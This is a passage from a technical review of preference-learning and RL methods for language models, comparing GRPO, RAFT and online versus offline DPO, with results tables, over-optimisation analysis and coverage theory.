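| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62.0 | 57.3 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |

The paper describes the methods as comparable on GSM8K, but training only on correct responses trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points on all four models. Adding wrong responses closed part or all of that gap. On Countdown, no method was consistently better. Training only on correct responses led by 6 points on the smallest model and trailed by 18 on the next.

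Carrino and colleagues trained similar models on 1,800 GSM8K problems using LoRA, with eight responses per prompt. These are the averages on five English mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, correct-leaning half only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

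The third row shows GRPO trained only on responses that score above their group's average. On the smallest model, both this version and RAFT collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps, and RAFT finished far below the untrained model's 19.8. Carrino and colleagues blame the lack of negative feedback. Their reward may also have contributed, because it gave 0.1 points for correct formatting, so RAFT could still train on a well-formatted wrong answer when no sample was correct. On the other two models, RAFT trailed GRPO by only 1.3 and 1.1 points.

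Larger models are also at risk of instability. In *Aletheia*, which trains models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code, wrong responses mattered most for stable training at the larger sizes. Wrong responses helped models of every size pick the best program by a similar amount, but helped larger models more with ranking all the programs.

The gap was wider for web agents, which complete tasks on websites over many steps. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models and tested them on 1,167 tasks from unfamiliar websites. A modified GRPO succeeded on 45.4% of tasks with one model and 44.4% with the other, against 39.3% and 40.5% for RAFT++. On the hardest tasks, the second model succeeded 11.3% of the time with GRPO and 5.2% with RAFT++. Successes on such tasks are rare, so RAFT++ had little to learn from. Each result is the best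 test-set score from a single training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

### What happens when the policy samples only once?

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found the largest consistent gap when comparing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a counting task. Each problem specifies a range of integers and how to filter and transform them, and the answer is a single number such as a count or median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on at most 100 prompts, using three random seeds per method, and registered the hypotheses and success criterion before training.

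The fine-tuning method sampled 192 responses per prompt from the starting model, kept all the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. Chaudhry tried 27 configurations for this method but used a single existing recipe for GRPO, so GRPO's lead is unlikely to be due to poor tuning of the other method's learning rate or training length.

| Training prompts | Fine-tuning on one set of samples | Three rounds of resampling | GRPO | GRPO's lead over one set |
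|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | not tested | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | not tested | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved by the starting model | 66.9 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Only the 10.9-point comparison was part of the original plan. In that comparison, GRPO drew 19,200 samples and fine-tuning had 14,016, but both methods had the same number of samples in the other two comparisons, and GRPO led by similar margins. Some GRPO responses hit the length limit and counted as wrong. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points even if every fine-tuning response that hit the limit counted as right.

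Unlike RAFT, fine-tuning on a single set of samples draws no new responses as the policy improves. If the policy gets better at a hard problem, RAFT's next round contains more correct solutions to it. In the mixed-difficulty set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. On hard test problems, fine-tuning scored 23% to 30%, compared with 29% for the starting model and 41% to 58% for GRPO.

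Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The other 7.7 can't be attributed only to GRPO's use of wrong answers, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate and drew more responses. Even the 3.2 points are uncertain, because testing the same model on another computer could change its score by up to 2.3 points, and the resampled version also trained for more steps.

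The experiment covers one artificial task and one base model. Fine-tuning on a single set of samples did not clearly improve on the starting model's 67.3%, so the comparison is with a method that barely worked here. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of correct responses per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the gaps differ

The table puts GRPO's lead beside how often each method refreshed its samples. A negative number means that GRPO was behind.

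| Study | Method trained on good responses only | New samples | GRPO's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | RAFT++ | Every batch | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Yao and colleagues | RAFT++ | Every batch | 0.0 and 1.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Correct responses only | Every batch | −1.3 to 2.2 with one attempt |
| Xiong and colleagues | RAFT | Every batch | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| *RL in Name Only?* | Filtered fine-tuning | Every batch | 2.6 to 4.7 on GSM8K; −6.3 to 17.9 on Countdown |
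| Carrino and colleagues | RAFT | Every batch | 1.1 to 16.9 |
| Bai and colleagues | RAFT++ | Continuously | 6.1 and 3.9 |
| Chaudhry | Filtered fine-tuning | Three times | 7.7 |
| Chaudhry | Filtered fine-tuning | Once | 8.4 to 10.9 |

Sampling frequency explains part of the pattern, since the consistently large gaps come from the study that sampled once or three times. The web-agent experiment also supports this explanation, but only suggestively, because the systems it compared differed in other ways too. An earlier system with a similar loss, which waited for each update before collecting more data, reached 42.9%. RAFT++ reached 39.3% in the faster system, where samples could be up to two updates old.

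Tuning explains more of the gap between RAFT and policy gradients than the choice of algorithm does. Importance weights and clipping closed 3.8 of the 4.0 points between RAFT and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the 16.9-point gap comes from a RAFT run that collapsed. The task also matters, because RAFT does best when the policy often succeeds and there are many different prompts, as in the experiments with 860,000 problems. It has more trouble with hard tasks, which supply few correct examples.

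The result also depends on when training stops. A comparison that ended after 50 iterations could favour RAFT++, while a longer one could favour GRPO. This suggests starting with RAFT and switching to GRPO once progress slows, but the one direct test found no improvement. *PhysProver* (2026), on proving physics theorems, reports 35.6% accuracy after RAFT and the same accuracy after further GRPO training on the same prompts. The paper suggests that the second stage may need new prompts.

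## Does the advantage over DPO come from fresh samples or from the loss?

Most of the advantage comes from fresh samples. When researchers keep the loss the same and change only the source of the responses, online training usually scores clearly higher. Replacing DPO's loss with that of GRPO or RLOO, while keeping the samples fresh, usually changes scores much less and in no consistent direction. The loss matters more when the samples are out of date, and fresh samples help only if the judge that labels them is good enough.

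Online DPO, which combines DPO's loss with fresh samples, makes it possible to separate the two factors.

### How DPO goes online

Online DPO repeats three steps:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge, which can be a reward model or another language model, to pick the better one.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on that pair.

Some developers draw more than two responses per prompt. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. For mathematics, they pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skip prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

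In online DPO, the policy's parameters determine both the probabilities inside the loss and which responses the policy samples. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ignores the effect on sampling when calculating the gradient and treats each sampled pair as fixed data. REINFORCE relies on that effect, since its gradient estimates how changing the parameters would shift the policy towards better responses.

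*Iterative DPO* follows the same steps in large blocks. The policy answers a large set of prompts, the judge labels the answers, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on the whole set before it generates new answers. A run may have only three rounds. Semi-online DPO refreshes the samples more often, for example every 10 updates. At each refresh, developers can also replace the reference model with the latest policy, which allows more drift from the original SFT model.

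### Over-optimisation

It isn't obvious why fresh samples should help, because in a standard pipeline the reward model learns from the same human comparisons as offline DPO, and online training adds no new human judgements. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent that tries something new receives the true reward for it.

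An imperfect reward model also leads to over-optimisation. Suppose its score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. A response that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, because on average half of the score is error. If the policy moves to unfamiliar responses, where the error variance is four times as large, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 0.8, so expected quality has fallen even though the score has risen.

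A *KL–quality curve* plots the true quality of training checkpoints against their KL divergence from the SFT model. The curve typically rises to a peak and then falls. If one method's curve is higher than another's at the same KL, it gains more quality for the same drift. A method can also move along its curve faster or slower, which affects training time but not the best quality it can reach.

Offline DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In a summarisation experiment by Guo and colleagues, its win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps.

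*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes different remedies for offline and online training. Offline, developers can add a pessimistic term that discourages responses the dataset doesn't cover. In the DPO version, this amounts to extra supervised fine-tuning on responses that represent the dataset. Online, developers can add an optimistic term that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses, because the judge can then label them.

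### The same loss on fixed and fresh data

Tang and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5, an older Google language model, with the same loss online and offline, then compared the curves of quality against KL divergence. The loss was IPO, the squared-loss alternative to DPO. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model replaced human judges, so they could measure true quality exactly.

The golden model relabelled the response pairs in four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model with 770 million parameters trained on the same pairs and then labelled fresh responses. The golden model compared each trained policy with a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

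Both methods over-optimised, but online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally had a higher win rate at the same KL. The gap was wide for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. More tuning is unlikely to explain the online method's advantage. The online method used one configuration throughout, which earlier work had tuned for summarisation, whereas the offline results came from a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths.

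Tang and colleagues then tested several possible explanations.

Online training covers a wider range of responses, but that alone can't explain most of its advantage over offline training. The researchers saved every pair and label from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on this data in its original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same data in the same sequence. When the order was random, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. In the original order, each pair comes from the current policy. After shuffling, the policy may train early on responses it would not yet produce, and late on responses it has moved away from. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to be perfectly fresh.

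To test whether the original responses were too poor, the researchers replaced both responses in every pair with samples from the much better final online policy and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Fixed data worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which suggests that closeness to the policy being trained matters more than high quality.

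A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also judge responses through its implicit reward. The separate judge was more accurate than the offline policy, so online training did have better feedback. But a policy's accuracy as a judge did not predict the quality of its responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed around or below 50% and wrote better responses. Making an offline policy a better judge is therefore unlikely to close the gap in response quality.

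To test the role of the contrastive loss, the researchers also replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses, which resembles RAFT with k = 2. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. But this time the shuffled online data gave about the same results as online training, so with a RAFT-like loss, which responses the model trains on may matter more than their order.

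The gap remained with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks tested, larger policies learned much more from the shuffled online data, but the gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly as policy size increased.

These experiments isolate the effect of the data more cleanly than most later work, but the models are small and now old, and the "true" preferences came from another model. Tang and colleagues left out policy gradients because they saw no clear way to run PPO offline, so their study can't show whether DPO's loss matches a policy gradient when both use fresh samples.

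### Refreshing the samples less often

Lanchantin and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 by training a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO at different refresh intervals and with fully online GRPO. All the mathematics runs used the same answer checker for reward, and all the chat runs used the same 8-billion-parameter reward model.

For mathematics, the table gives the average accuracy over 50 attempts per problem:

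| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of the improvement on Math500. Refreshing the samples every 100 steps provided the rest, and refreshing them at every step added nothing. The standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the differences among the last four rows are too small to rank them.

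The differences were larger for chat. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, each with two versions of GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
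| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points and beat GRPO on three of the four measures. Refreshing every 100 steps made chat training unstable. These runs used only 1,000 prompts, so the policy went through all of them about three times between refreshes.

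Longer answers may account for part of the improvement in chat. The reward model tended to score longer answers higher, and responses grew during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the effect by adjusting for length when they chose checkpoints, and AlpacaEval's length control also reduces it.

Two further experiments changed the loss while the policy kept learning mathematics from its own recent samples. GRPO trains on every response, whereas DPO normally uses two, so the first experiment used a version of DPO that pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. The second combined this loss with GRPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference.

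### Which losses tolerate stale samples?

The loss becomes more important as samples age. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) varied both the loss and the age of the samples, using a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR summarisation. In each round, the policy generated enough responses for N updates, so the samples were fresh for the first update and more outdated for each later one. Training lasted 256 updates, so with N = 64 the policy generated new responses only four times. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, separate from the one used in training, measured true quality.

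PPO did best with N = 1 and almost as well with N = 2, but did worse at higher values. Its results for all values of N still lay on roughly the same KL–quality curve, so stale samples slowed PPO's progress along the curve but did not lower it. Tang and colleagues did find a lower curve for offline training, but most of their offline data did not come from recent versions of the policy being trained.

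With fresh samples, PPO slightly outperformed online DPO. As the samples aged, PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance, although Noukhovitch and colleagues had modified RLOO to cope better with old data. Online DPO held up best and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. Fine-tuning on the better of two samples also did poorly with old data, so they suggest that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting good and bad responses.

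Larger policies were less sensitive. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the N = 64 run finished close to the best result. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot with online DPO, using either fresh samples or samples one update old. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, while the SFT model won 31.8%.

Policy gradients work poorly with old samples partly because of the importance weights that correct for the samples' age. Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a response, so if each of 200 tokens has become 1.5% more probable, the response's weight is about 20. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) finds that a few responses with large weights can dominate the updates in REINFORCE and GRPO. Its method lowers the learning rate when this happens and uses a baseline designed for old samples. It kept training stable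 with samples up to 128 steps old.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple reinforcement-learning method that reuses old samples and matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code. Policy-gradient training may therefore not need samples as fresh as the earlier results suggest. If such methods work widely, the choice of loss will partly determine how fresh the samples must be.

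### How good must the judge be?

Online DPO needs a judge to label its new samples, while offline DPO uses existing labels. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with online DPO and used the much larger PaLM 2-L to label the pairs. Their offline DPO model learned from existing human preferences. Human raters preferred online DPO by 64% to 8% on summarisation, 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness, and rated the rest as ties. Online versions of IPO and SLiC, two other preference losses, also beat their offline versions on summarisation.

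These wide gaps combine the effects of fresh samples and a strong labeller. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller labellers. The table gives online DPO's win rate against four other models, with Google's Gemini Pro as the judge:

| Labeller | SFT model | Offline DPO | RL on AI labels | RL on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
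| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

When the labeller was the same size as the policy, online DPO still greatly improved on the SFT model but lost to offline DPO. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring online DPO 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46 on average for quality. In both evaluations, fresh samples did not make up for replacing human labels with a small model's labels.

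A labeller weaker than the policy can still be useful. When PaLM 2-XS labelled helpfulness data for the larger PaLM 2-S, online DPO beat offline DPO 59% of the time. Choosing between two answers can be easier than writing a good one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) nevertheless warns that online DPO with a weak labeller may underperform unless developers keep updating the labeller as the policy changes.

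### Closing the gap without repeated sampling

If the judge explains part of the online advantage, developers may be able to get that part from a fixed dataset. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method called DP3O. They first train a separate preference model on the dataset's pairs. This model then estimates, for each pair, the probability p̂ that a person would prefer the chosen response. DPO treats that probability as 1, while DP3O trains the policy towards:

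$$\text{target} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With α = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.7, the target is 0.85. If β = 0.1, the loss for that pair is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by about 17. DPO would keep widening the difference without limit.

The researchers compared the methods on HH dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences and judged the results. In two further tests, they reversed 30% or 45% of the labels. The table shows the average of each method's win rates against the SFT model and the dataset's chosen responses:

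| Method | Clean labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took 42% less training time than iterative DPO. The paper calls DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but iterative DPO still led by 4.7 points. Two methods that soften every label by a constant amount did worse than ordinary DPO, so softer targets alone don't explain DP3O's gain. The preference model's estimates evidently provided useful information.

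The other half of the gap may come from fresh samples, although iterative DPO also selects the best and worst of several responses, which gives it clearer contrasts. Iterative DPO scored higher than offline DPO only after the third round. After two rounds, its average was 61.8, slightly below offline DPO's.

Iterative DPO can fail when labels are wrong, because its preference model learns from the faulty labels and then applies what it learned to every new batch. In tests with 45% of labels reversed, iterative DPO got worse with each round. DP3O did not collapse and stayed 2.3 points ahead of offline DPO.

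Another approach is to choose the fixed data more carefully. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for agents that do research on the web, where each attempt is long and expensive. The fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and the developers pair the two best with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs for ordinary DPO. The data are offline, but they come from the same model that DPO starts from, and this is the kind of fixed data that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

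*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a way of choosing responses before training that, in theory, lets DPO converge in two rounds. In the paper's experiments, DPO with samples from the current policy still beat DPO with older data.

### What follows for REINFORCE?

If online DPO does as well as a policy gradient, REINFORCE's lead over offline DPO is mainly evidence that fresh, scored samples help. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues roughly separate the effect of the samples from that of the loss. Moving from offline to online DPO raised all seven scores, by 3.2 to 29.9 points. Moving from online DPO to GRPO lowered five scores and raised two, with changes between −7.9 and +3.9 points.

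The comparison by He and colleagues, which included RLOO itself, supports the same conclusion. Online DPO and RLOO performed almost equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. In a smaller test, Guo and colleagues trained online DPO with the same reward model as their reinforcement-learning baseline, and online DPO performed better.

This changes how to interpret the 2024 test by Ahmadian and colleagues, which had no online DPO run. Later results suggest that one would have closed much of the gap between RLOO and offline DPO. RAFT's lead over DPO in the same test also fits this explanation.

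The similar results are not surprising, because online DPO and two-sample RLOO differ only in how they weight each pair.

The evidence that DPO with fresh samples performs as well as GRPO is still limited. Lanchantin and colleagues used a single starting model, and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. In the mathematics test by Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO scored well below GRPO, so occasionally refreshing the samples isn't always enough. Online DPO also needs a judge and repeated sampling, so adopting it means giving up much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

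## Why can learning from fixed pairs go wrong?

A fixed dataset compares only a few of the responses a policy could give. DPO can fit those comparisons and still move probability to responses that nobody has judged. It may also need more pairs than a reward model to learn the same preferences. Researchers have proved that both failures occur in small constructed problems, but it is less certain how much each contributes to the advantage of online methods in real language models.

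### The puzzle

Online RLHF usually does better than DPO, even though its reward model learns from the same human comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show why this is puzzling. A reward model can't hold more information about human preferences than its training data, so using one can lose information but not add any.

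They also prove that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy under three conditions:

1. Both methods find the exact optimum of their objectives.
2. The reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward.
3. The network can represent the best DPO solution among all possible policies.

The result holds for any number of pairs, whichever responses they cover. Suppose reward-model training produces a reward r. By the second condition, r equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π that the network can represent. The target policy for RLHF is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so it is π. DPO fits the same set of rewards to the same pairs with the same loss, so it also produces π.

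In practice, the two methods give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR summarisation with offline and online DPO, keeping almost everything else the same. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same pairs, and the reward model had only one extra linear layer. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO on the same human data. At least one of the three conditions must therefore fail for real models.

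### Responses outside the data

Xu and colleagues use an example with three possible responses and a single pair, in which a person preferred y₁ to y₂, to show how DPO can go wrong.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum when b = 0, no matter how the policy divides the remaining probability between y₁ and y₃. A policy that gives y₃ 90% of the time and y₁ 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives y₁. RLHF rules out the first policy because any probability on y₃ would make the KL penalty infinite.

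A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives y₃ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally. The DPO loss still doesn't depend on y₃. The policy in the second row now has a KL divergence of about 6 from the reference model, so with β = 0.1, RLHF subtracts about 0.6 points from its reward. But if the reward model overrated y₃ and scored it 0.84 points above y₁, RLHF would also produce y₃ nine times as often as y₁. So RLHF is safer here only if the reward model gives sensible scores to responses outside its training data.

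Even if a bad minimum exists, training may not reach it. Xu and colleagues tested whether it does, using small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses. For one response that wasn't in the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes on unseen responses, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from following those mistakes.

### How much must the data cover?

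Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a general condition on *coverage*. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, and ask how much more often another policy could give any of them:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

*Global coverage* requires this bound to hold for every possible policy, while *local coverage* requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

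They criticise the example by Xu and colleagues for allowing arbitrarily large errors in DPO's implicit reward, and for assuming that people always prefer y₁, which would require an infinite reward gap. Their own example needs only a tiny error. Suppose β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit reward, after adjusting for the prompt-level constant, is 0.01 too low for both y₁ and y₂. Each then has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its correct probability. The missing 9.5% must go to y₃, the only other response. If the reference model never gives y₃, the KL divergence is infinite, even though the implicit reward is almost perfect on all the data.

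Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO can learn accurately on the dataset and still produce a poor policy. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the global coverage constant and ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. RLHF has the same kind of guarantee, with the smaller local coverage constant in place of C.

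The RLHF guarantee requires the reward model's scores to stay between −R′ and R′. Moving away from the reference model can then raise the reward by at most 2R′, so the optimal policy's KL divergence can't exceed 2R′/β. Without this limit, RLHF would also fail on the three-response example. Developers commonly impose a limit by clipping or normalising rewards, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

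These guarantees are hard to apply to language models. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C for global coverage would be at least 10³⁰ and DPO's guarantee would be useless. The local constant can also grow exponentially with the KL divergence. RLHF's worst-case guarantee is provably never weaker than DPO's, but the proofs don't predict the size of the gap in an actual training run.

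### When the chosen response becomes less likely

For each response, DPO takes the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3. In the first case, however, the policy gives the chosen response only 37% as often as the reference model does. Both responses have become less likely, so other responses must have become more likely.

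DPO training often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both also fall on test data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

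DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, and the lost probability can go to answers with a similar or an opposite meaning. Both happened in a very simple experiment, where DPO trained each model on one prompt with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.

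DPO can shift probability towards a token that means the opposite of the chosen one, because of how a language model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the network's internal state. On a single pair, DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), because the negative meaning they share cancels out. A step in that direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 0.5. Once "Never" is rare, each further step moves probability from "No" to "Yes".

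For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of the chosen responses rose in sets with low scores but fell in sets with high scores, and the drop grew with the score. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

The damage can be serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge preferred refusals. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, so the model had to learn to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models were trained on their own responses, so training on another model's responses can't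 explain the drops.

An online method could correct this because, unlike a fixed dataset, it provides feedback on the policy's current answers. As the policy began to comply with unsafe requests, it would sample those answers and the judge would give them low scores.

Falling likelihood can also be desirable, because if neither response in a pair is very good, the best policy should give both less often. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The pairs covered only 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less likely and the unseen best response more likely, because the shared features let them generalise. Without those features, DPO still raised the probability of unseen responses, but had no information about which were good.

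Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting. They use a simplified mathematical model of training to explain what causes displacement, but they can't predict in general which responses will gain the probability.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues suspect that for many language tasks, judging a response is easier than writing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. On their account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for judging responses, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO searches among all the policies that the network can express, which takes more data. If the reward model and the policy are networks of equal size, this explanation requires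 that training find simple rules from fewer examples, even in a network that could express complicated ones. There is some evidence for this in other areas of deep learning, but it is an assumption here.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why DPO's learning target is more complicated. A reward model only has to score the finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so at each token it needs to know how good the possible continuations are. The correct value of a token is:

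$$q^*(y_t) = \begin{cases} r^*(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token}\\[4pt] \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(q^*(s)/\beta)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r* is the true reward and s is the next token, drawn from the reference model. Suppose β = 1 and a first token can lead to a response with reward 2 or one with reward 0. If the reference model produces each half the time, the first token's value is 1.43. If it produces the better one only 10% of the time, the value is 0.49. DPO's target changes even though the rewards of the finished responses, which a reward model would learn, stay the same.

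Several experiments by Swamy and colleagues support their explanation. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

Two further experiments used tasks where the online advantage should disappear. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, so generating was about as simple as judging. Online DPO added about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. A judge would have to memorise all the reference summaries, and a model that had done so could write them out. Online DPO added nothing on this task.

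Both results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the pairs cover the possibilities better, which means Song and colleagues' theory also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the learned reward model may have been inaccurate.

The researchers also tested rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
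| Offline DPO drifts too far from the reference model | Same form of regularisation online and offline | Online DPO still won |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | All pairs written by the SFT model | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | Choosing the best of N new responses | Reward models did better, but they were also better on familiar data |

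The first test is weaker than it looks because DPO's constraint acts only on the responses in its pairs. Even with the same loss and the same β, an online policy is constrained on its own responses, while an offline policy is constrained on responses from another source. The last result supports the rival explanation but does not explain why reward models learn better.

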